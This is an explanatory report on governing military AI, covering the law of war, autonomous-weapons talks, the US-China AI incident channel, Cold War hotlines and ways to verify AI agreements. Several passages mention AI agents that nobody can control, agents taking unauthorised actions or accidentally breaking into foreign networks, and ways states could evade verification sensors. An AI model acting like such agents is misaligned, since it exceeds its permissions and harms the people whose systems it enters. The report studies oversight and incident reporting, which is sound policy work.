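McNeil concedes that the UN cannot pass binding resolutions to redistribute control over AI. In practice, it can therefore either help countries obtain existing technology or leave them to negotiate alone with the companies that supply it, often on worse terms. Open-weight models partly solve this problem, because a country can inspect their behaviour without the developer's permission. But the country then has to find and repair the models' faults itself, and most of the best open-weight models come from China.

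## Which international rules cover military AI, and where do they stop?

Armed forces must obey the law of war whatever technology they use. That law governs whom they may attack and how much care they must take, but it doesn't specify how often an AI system may pick the wrong target. Voluntary declarations cover testing in more detail, though neither the United States nor China endorsed the most recent one. Governments have discussed rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years.

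### The law of war

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish between civilians and combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A commander who orders a strike that AI recommended has the same duties as one who chose the target without AI.

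The law judges a mistaken attack largely by what the attackers knew and how carefully they checked. Suppose two commanders each bomb a school, believing it is a barracks. The first studied recent images that seemed to show soldiers there, while the second checked only a ten-year-old map. The first may have acted lawfully and the second probably did not, although the harm is the same. A state owes compensation if it breaks the law, but it may owe nothing for an honest mistake. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, without admitting liability.

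Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, imposes a separate duty before a weapon reaches the battlefield. A party that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol has more than 170 parties, including China and Russia. The United States never ratified it but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

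Legal reviews of new weapons assess whether an army could use the weapon lawfully. Reliability matters only indirectly, in that a weapon too unreliable to direct at a specific military target is indiscriminate and therefore illegal. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to the reviews suggests looking at failure rates but gives no maximum. Two states could therefore both meet their obligations even if one approved a drone that misidentifies one vehicle in 20 and the other rejected a drone that misidentifies one in 200.

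Article 36 does not require a state to tell anyone the result. If ten armies buy the same missile and one finds a fault in its targeting software, the other nine may not learn of the fault until they hit the wrong target. Governments have a good reason to keep such faults secret, since an enemy could use them to defeat the weapon. Turkey, which is not a party to the protocol, insisted in September 2026 that new rules should not require states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript.

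### Voluntary promises

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. It covers every military use of AI, including software that only advises people. Endorsing states agree to test their systems throughout their service life, train staff to recognise automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not.

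The declaration has no inspections or penalties. It has no expiry date, but its standing is now doubtful. The Trump administration has declined to endorse a similar text and has ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, which the declaration resembles in many places.

That similar text came from a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The table combines figures from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, with two counts for the last summit. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending had signed by the close. A later list on the Spanish foreign ministry's page for the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 signatories.

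| Summit | Text | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35, later 45 | No | No |

The reported explanations are more about the summit as a whole than the two absent powers. Delegates told Reuters, whose story Dawn carried, that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate. A UN researcher who advised on the process said some were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want restrictions but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not. That explanation fits Washington and Beijing best, though neither has publicly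 confirmed it.

The A Coruña text contains 20 principles, including robust testing, risk assessment and clear chains of command. States would share information about their national oversight "where consistent with national security", which lets each decide how much to reveal. RSIS notes that the text left out three of the five main recommendations of an expert commission that the summits had set up. Two of these were a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons and a permanent forum for dialogue, where governments could have discussed an accident without waiting for the next summit.

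The UN General Assembly had taken up military AI before the A Coruña summit, in 2024 and 2025 resolutions sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea. The 2025 resolution called for a three-day exchange of views in Geneva, scheduled for June 2026. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), has also published voluntary guidelines that companies supplying military AI could follow without waiting for their governments.

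### The draft on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Separate protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

A group of government experts spent 30 days between 2024 and 2026 drafting elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. Their December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. The chair later explained that a system's capability matters, regardless of what its designers intended. The American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, can fire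 automatically, so it would probably count as one even when a crew approves each launch.

The December draft addressed several causes of accidents. It called for tests that realistically simulate combat, measures against automation bias, and limits on where and how long a weapon operates and how many attacks it makes. A system could not significantly change its own mission without human intervention. States would also have to investigate incidents that might have broken the law of war, but each state would investigate itself and have no duty to share its findings. An accidental exchange of fire between two navies might not fall under this requirement.

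The final text, which the experts adopted by consensus in September 2026, is weaker. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* relays a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on the last day revising it behind closed doors. They removed requirements that autonomous weapons be "predictable" and "reliable" and that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, adds that the American and Russian delegations each had about ten lawyers and that smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

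The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Austria's public statement supports part of the story. The Austrian delegate complained the following week that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. France listed what was still missing, including details of testing and legal reviews of modified weapons. The United States also said the experts needed more time to decide when to review a modification. Such reviews matter because a software update can change overnight how a weapon chooses its targets.

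"Reliable" would have meant little without a number, but states have agreed on such numbers before. Under the convention's 1996 rules on mines, no more than 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. The United States, China and Russia all accepted these rules.

A mine's timer is much easier to test than targeting software. To be 95% confident that something fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. An army can afford that many trials of a cheap timer, but it may fire an expensive missile only 30 times in tests. Even if all 30 succeed, the failure rate could still be almost 10%. Simulation can supply more trials, but only for conditions that somebody thought to simulate. A rule on the quality of the tests may therefore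 be more practical than a maximum error rate.

### Two more years

In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it and that nine states, including China, abstained. The resolution was not binding, and at the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva the next month, any opponent that belonged to the convention could block the result.

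On the first day, Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate, so the conference could not adopt an agenda. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its conduct in Ukraine.

Cyprus Mail's *US and Russia resist binding rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes three proposals. The chair wanted two years to negotiate a binding protocol, the United States wanted five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, and Britain, France and Germany wanted to leave the legal status open. The conference ended on November 21 by adopting the chair's two-year timetable and leaving the legal status open. Experts will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate avoids the word "negotiate" because some delegations objected to it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks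 to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

American and Russian officials argue that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. Russia added in September that these weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The officials have a point about responsibility, since a commander cannot escape blame by blaming a machine. But existing law sets no standard for testing, and the two governments removed a first step toward one from the new text.

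The other powers' positions are less clear. According to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, China says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". This wording allows it to support a treaty without accepting one soon. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, relaying The Guardian, lists Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of a binding law, but France had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate.

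The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said the conference had missed an opportunity, according to Anews. Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots said the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk", and another campaigner said it put off dealing with the problem. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was more positive because the route to a binding treaty remains open.

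Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that some observers want states to consider talks outside the convention. Governments banned cluster munitions that way in 2008. Russia could not veto such a treaty, but it could refuse to join. The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban on cluster munitions, and both Russia and Ukraine have used them in their current war. South Africa favours a binding treaty but warned against moving the talks, because the convention includes the main military powers.

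### Would a ban reduce accidents?

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and for limits on the rest. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, sees relatively little risk in a warship's automatic defences, because they fire at incoming missiles with recognisable signatures far from civilians. Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons* reports that he is more concerned about weapons that circle in search of an enemy radar, because the radar might be on a building that civilians also use.

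A ban on weapons that target people would prevent some terrible mistakes. For example, a weapon may fail to detect that a soldier has surrendered since it was launched. But the accidents most likely to start a war between great powers involve ships, aircraft and missiles, which this ban would not cover. The ban on unpredictable weapons would cover them, but each state would judge its own weapons, and a flaw often stays hidden until conditions change.

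The ICRC cites the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as proof that early action works. Countries agreed to that ban before armies used the lasers widely, and armies gave up little because they had other ways to disable an enemy. Autonomous drones are already more valuable to armies than blinding lasers were, because they can keep working when the enemy jams their radio link.

The ban would not cover decision-support systems at all, because they do not fire anything. The table compares the ban's likely effect on four cases with the effects of stricter testing and human control.

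| Case | Ban on unpredictable and anti-personnel weapons | Stricter testing | Stricter human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot shootdowns, 2003 | Little effect | Large, if the army had to fix known faults | Small without more time and information |
| Minab school strike, 2026 | None | Some, if tests included outdated records | Large, if someone had checked the site |
| Chatbot's report on a Chinese ship, 2026 | None | Some | Large, if the analyst had checked the source |
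| Uncrewed boat fires on a rival's ship (hypothetical) | Depends on how states define "unpredictable" | Some | Large for the first shot |

The number of mistakes a ban prevents also depends on what replaces the banned weapons. Suppose an army makes 1,000 strikes. Autonomous weapons carry out 100 and get 5% wrong, while people approve the other 900 from AI recommendations and get 2% wrong, for a total of 23 mistakes. If a ban moves the 100 autonomous strikes to human approval, with the same 2% error rate, the total falls to 20. A testing rule that cut both error rates by a quarter would prevent almost six mistakes, compared with three under the ban. If the autonomous weapons had been wrong only 1% of the time, the ban would have added a mistake.

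The case for restricting autonomous weapons is stronger than a count of their mistakes suggests, because a faulty weapon can keep firing before anyone notices. Limiting the number of attacks helps even when testing has failed. A weapon that needs a person's approval to continue after five attacks can hit at most five wrong targets before that check, however bad its software is. In a working paper for the September talks, the ICRC (2026) also proposed restricting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. Such objects, like tanks, remain military, whereas a building can become a school without anyone updating its label.

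Rules on human control need similar detail to be effective. The September text still requires control and human judgement, but an officer who approves a target every few seconds could arguably meet that requirement. Under the December draft, states were to prevent automation bias "as much as possible", but the draft did not set a minimum time for examining a target or specify what evidence the reviewer must see. Such requirements would still have applied only to autonomous weapons. The Political Declaration and the REAIM documents are the military AI texts that most clearly cover software that recommends targets, but no state has to follow them.

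## What have the United States and China agreed about AI incidents?

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents, although neither has joined the latest declaration on military AI. Nothing they have published defines an incident, names the officials who would answer, or sets a deadline for giving notice.

### From nuclear weapons to AI incidents

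Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington research institute, noted that it was unclear what form the talks would take or what they would cover.

The two governments met in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the American delegation consisted of technical experts, while China's included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this was because Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship and Washington saw them as specialised work on AI risk.

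At a meeting in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their written accounts. This statement of principle covers only one decision and provides no way to check that either side keeps to it.

AI returned to the agenda when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The two leaders agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads US relations with China, promised a "protocol" meant mainly to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. At that stage, the United States aimed to prevent misuse more than accidents.

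AI accidents became part of the talks on September 20, when Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated for 12 hours in New York. Bessent said afterwards that he wanted "an incident line", according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. He said the next step would be to define shared protocols for critical threats, including AI agents that nobody can control. Trump and Xi approved the talks and the channel in Washington later that week.

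### Two versions of the September agreement

Each government published its own text. The table compares the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) with the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The White House quotations come from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

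| | White House | China's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
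| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |

The only real disagreement is over what to call AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", while Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording". Both governments' terms mean all AI, so the two texts should cover the same systems. But an official who took "super intelligence" literally might not report a chatbot's error or a fault in simple targeting software, and either could cause a crisis now.

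The Chinese text also records a separate promise by the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Neither text explains how this arrangement relates to the AI channel. If an uncrewed American boat fired on a Chinese ship, the Pentagon might want to use the military line and Beijing the AI channel.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi later said the leaders had agreed to use the dialogue and to jointly prevent "the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). An agent's accidental break-in to a foreign network is better described as an "incident" than as "misuse".

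### What the Shenzhen meeting added

Bessent described a fuller agenda on November 10, before the leaders met again. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. He also said that the two sides would use the channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He added that Americans should have "no illusions" about their differences with China.

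Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed to draw up an action plan for US-China relations as a whole, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Xinhua report doesn't mention the incident channel or any exchange of testing practices. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had not published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared.

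Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes", as Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports. In the same interview, he also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation" should begin without a human, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

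The first version would require a person's involvement every time a warship's automatic defences fired. The second would allow an uncrewed boat to open fire on its own, because a single shot is not a major operation. Even the first might allow AI to start an attack while a person only watches, as the Pentagon's new targeting doctrine envisions, because watching is arguably a form of involvement.

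VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Xinhua's account says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained by November 28 how the pledge would work. The 2024 statement covered much less, but each side can quote it to the other. The leaders were able to agree on a text about weapons in Shenzhen, where they and President Vladimir Putin of Russia jointly declared that a nuclear war "must never be fought".

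### "Brakes" and "coordination"

After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In Shenzhen, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen "communication and coordination" to guard against AI's safety risks. These statements are compatible, because Xi did not publicly ask Trump to slow down, and coordination could mean as little as an incident channel, which Trump had already accepted.

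Each country's position also suits its place in the AI race. A country that is behind gives up little by calling for coordination, and it would gain if the leader slowed down. Trump accused China of seeking this when he said that the Chinese "want to stop our progress". Xi has not offered to limit China's own AI development.

In November, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but he told the Asia-Pacific summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He may have meant that each country should set its own rules. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had made that distinction in September, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An incident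 channel is compatible with that position because it doesn't oblige anyone to change or delay a model.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP (via The Straits Times) that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks. If so, American support could fade as China catches up. When performance largely decides who wins, rivals have the most reason to cut back on safety if they are evenly matched, so the talks could end when they are most needed.

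### What the two governments have left open

The first gap is that the September texts don't define "incident" or any other basic term. In July, the consultant Paul Triolo had expected the governments to begin by agreeing on such terms, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in the AFP report whether an incident would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. The theft would be deliberate, the intrusion might not be, and the crash could happen without anyone doing anything wrong.

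Stan reports that the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. This would limit the number of alerts, but a company might not recognise a small break-in as a threat to another country's security until that country had reacted. A very low threshold could produce too many alerts. If American developers recorded 1,000 unauthorised actions by agents in a year and Washington reported them all, Chinese officials would receive almost three notices a day. If only ten of those actions could alarm Beijing, 99% of the notices would be trivial, and officials might stop reading them carefully.

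It is also unclear who would answer. Bessent and He can reach their presidents quickly, but neither runs the agencies that would have to judge whether an intrusion was an attack. They also handle trade, so a trade dispute could interrupt the channel if they ran it. The current trade truce expires in January 2027, and Beijing has threatened to retaliate against new American limits on its access to chips.

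Neither text sets a deadline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what kind of notice each side would give. A message saying only that an incident had occurred would count as using the channel, and so would a full set of logs.

A deadline for governments would achieve little if companies could stay silent. During the 83 days before OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach, the US government could not have warned Australia, even over an instant line, unless OpenAI had told it first. The United States still has no general requirement for companies to report incidents. China has required network operators since November 2025 to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but those rules mainly cover attacks on an operator's own network and may not apply when a Chinese company's agent breaks into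 an American company's systems.

### Earlier hotlines and accident agreements

The Cold War produced several arrangements of this kind, and most of them settled at least some of these questions.

| Arrangement | What it covers | Who communicates | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 | Any emergency, as the leaders see fit | Heads of government | At any hour, but with no duty to send anything |
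| US-Soviet nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war | The two governments | Immediately |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Collisions and dangerous manoeuvres by warships and military aircraft | The two navies | Signals on the spot and a yearly review |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | A radioactive release that could affect safety in another country | National contact points, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency | "Forthwith" |
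| US-China AI channel, agreed 2026 | Undefined | Unannounced | Unannounced |

The hotline followed the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The original link was a pair of teleprinters, although Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the AI channel to a Cold War "red telephone". The Americans and Soviets each wrote in their own language, which gave translators time to work and leaders time to think. Operators tested the line every hour.

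The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in June 1967, when Israel attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and said it had mistaken the ship for an Egyptian one. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate. The message came from someone with the authority to send it, and Soviet forces could check it against what the aircraft then did. A government that receives an explanation for a network intrusion has much less evidence to check it against.

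For the hotline's first eight years, neither side had a duty to report accidents. The 1971 agreement required them to report one kind of accident that both feared. The AI channel resembles the hotline of 1963, except that it doesn't yet have known users.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement followed years of dangerous maneuvers between the American and Soviet navies. In May 1967, for example, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The agreement barred crews from simulating attacks on each other's ships and specified which signals to use. It did not limit the number of ships or where they could sail, so neither side gave up anything it valued in the wider rivalry. Naval officers ran it and reviewed complaints privately each year. But it could not prevent deliberate clashes. In 1988, Soviet ships rammed two American warships in the Black Sea because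 the two governments disagreed about the right to sail there.

That success would be hard to copy for AI. Two captains who nearly collide have both seen what happened, and their navies can order them to behave differently. After a break-in carried out with AI, the victim can see the intrusion and the AI's developer has its instructions and logs, but the government on the call may have neither kind of evidence.

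The early notification convention was a response to Chernobyl. Workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation two days after the explosion, before Moscow had told anyone abroad. Governments adopted the convention five months later, and the United States, China and Russia are all parties. A state first reports the time, place and nature of the accident, then adds the cause and other details as it learns them. Reporting in stages would suit AI incidents well, because the cause of an agent's behaviour can take weeks to establish.

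Radiation is easy to detect, which helps the convention because a government that stays silent about an accident will probably be found out. But detection does not always lead a government to admit an accident. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium that scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied any release, and no government has ever accepted responsibility. An AI agent can enter a foreign network without the victim noticing, so a government can stay silent with less risk, and a reporting rule without penalties is weaker. The convention also lets states choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, which suggests that military AI may be the first thing governments exclude from a similar agreement on AI.

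The most discouraging precedents for the AI channel come from the United States and China themselves. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a senior Chinese official. In 2021, Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, said that a hotline to Beijing had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

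The equipment worked, but these calls failed for political reasons. A Chinese duty officer can't speak for the government before its leaders have settled on a position. Beijing also withholds contact to show displeasure. In 2022, it cancelled several military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Isaac Kardon argued in a 2023 piece for the Carnegie Endowment that another collision like the one in 2001 would be "nearly impossible" to defuse because the two countries' claims at sea had hardened.

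A written system might avoid part of the problem. When an American AI agent causes an accident in China, Washington mainly needs Beijing to receive a message, and a duty officer can accept a message without the authority to answer it. But someone must still pass it to the people deciding how to respond. Hourly tests, as in 1963, would show whether anyone was there to receive messages.

### Are narrow talks worth having?

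The case for the talks is that they require little of either country. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told CBS News that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make stability more durable than friendship between two presidents would. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If Chan is right, the two countries must choose between a modest channel and none.

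The argument against these talks is that a government can point to them when people ask it to set limits. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without defined limits reserving certain decisions for humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. A promise that humans will be "involved" might make this worse if it persuaded the public that the problem was solved.

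History gives the second argument only limited support. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months after the hotline agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement one day before they signed their first limits on nuclear missiles. Narrow agreements did not crowd out broader ones in those years, although better relations may have produced both. The hotline also did not stop the arms race. The Soviet arsenal grew from about 4,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986.

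A channel can lower the chance that an accident leads to a war, but it doesn't lower the number of accidents. If there were 50 accidents, each with a 2% risk of war, a channel that halved each risk would cut the chance of at least one war from 64% to 39%. But if the two countries kept racing and the number of accidents doubled, the chance would rise back to 63%.

The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described is the most valuable item on the agenda because it could prevent some accidents. It is also harder to arrange than a hotline. Trump said in September that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, and sharing a useful test method can reveal how a model works or where it fails.

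## Can rivals check or share safety measures without giving away an advantage?

Washington and Beijing are planning to exchange testing practices, which raises two problems. If China promises to test its AI agents before release, American officials will want proof, but the proof could expose secrets about Chinese models. If the United States shares a technique that makes agents safer, Chinese companies might use it to build more capable ones.

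Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping a commitment. Ideally, it would prove compliance without exposing either side's most important secrets, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) call the difficulty of doing both the "transparency-security tradeoff". A company that opened its code and training data to inspectors could prove a great deal about its model, but a rival who saw the same material could copy the model or find its weaknesses.

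### Counting chips and finding data centres

Chips are the easiest part of AI to check, because they are physical objects that few companies can make. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors could therefore follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

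Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but only 15% to the buildings that house them. Epoch AI looked for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could probably find more.

Satellites can spot a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s (Nvidia chips that analysts use as a unit) draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a small building. A site a tenth of that size can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

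### Checking a training run without seeing the model

A count of a country's chips shows how much computing it could do, but not what computing it does. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe checking this by comparing the work a company declares with the work its chips could have done. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. Inspectors rerun samples of the declared work and estimate that all the declared work needed 15 million chip-hours. If power meters show that the chips were busy throughout, the company has to account for the remaining 6.6 million.

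The company could do this without handing over its model. It would first publish a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the file containing the model's weights. The string reveals nothing useful about the file, but any later change to the file would produce a mismatch. The company would then send the encrypted file to a neutral data centre that both states had built and guarded together. Software there would check the file against the string, run the rival's tests and release only the results. This would keep the weights secret from the rival and the tests secret from the company.

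Nobody has built such a centre. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after a few years of serious effort. Some leading chips already offer "confidential computing", which keeps data hidden even from the owner of the machine. Adding new security features to chips would take several years, and a rival might not trust them, because nobody can examine an entire finished advanced chip without destroying it.

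Devices outside the chip, such as sensors and taps on network cables, look quicker to deploy. Harack and colleagues think several months of focused work might be enough to deploy some. Baker and colleagues warn that states could probably get around such devices until research has advanced substantially. Both could be right, since building a device is easier than making it withstand a government determined to cheat.

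| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Large data centres | Available now |
| Tracking of new chips | Who receives them | Feasible, but no international scheme exists |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret sites and false declarations | Nearly ready, but of uncertain effectiveness |
| Sensors and network taps | Whether declared work matches the chips' activity | Months to build some, longer to make them secure |
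| Security features in chips | Which software and model a chip ran | Some exist, but new ones need years |
| Neutral data centre | Test results without the weights | Needs years of development |

### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Inspectors can confirm that the sensors are genuine and that no unrecorded cable leaves the building. But Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that inspectors can also learn things they don't need to know, such as how a data centre keeps out intruders. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory, dealt with a similar worry by allowing only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. Governments could likewise agree on instruments that measure only a data centre's power use.

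According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), states accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites by the International Atomic Energy Agency because they believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. Few governments have shown the same fear of AI accidents, so states may tolerate much less intrusion.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes whistleblowers and interviews as critical if governments want verification soon, because they need no new technology. Suppose a secret project employs 200 people and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it that year is 87%. If the state reduces each person's chance to 0.1% by picking loyal staff and threatening their families, the figure falls to 18%.

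*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies partly on the hope that people working on a dangerous project will be afraid of it. Its notes also discuss paying whistleblowers, but say governments might see this as paying their citizens to betray them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check whether limits on research are being followed, including automated code reviews and sting operations. Harack and colleagues think that methods that depend on people are too unreliable to support an agreement alone, but are useful alongside technical ones.

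### Why reliability is harder to verify than quantity

Arms control has worked best when inspectors could count or measure physical things. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors used neutron detectors to tell one type of Soviet missile from another, and experts could check the readings against an objective standard. AI has no equivalent measurement that would reveal a harmful failure in advance, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

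Unlike a missile, an AI system may also change after the inspectors leave. Suppose inspectors examine 50 uncrewed patrol boats and find that their software misidentifies one ship in 1,000. Over the next month, the navy updates the software, moves the boats to busier waters and replaces the experienced operators. The navy still has 50 boats, but their error rate could now be ten times as high.

A cryptographic commitment would show that the software had changed, but not whether the new version was worse. Inspectors could test every update, but they would then learn what the software recognises and how to fool it. A commitment also cannot record how well a crew is trained. Even a perfect test of the Patriot software in 2003 would not have revealed that one battery lacked identification codes and a direct link to headquarters.

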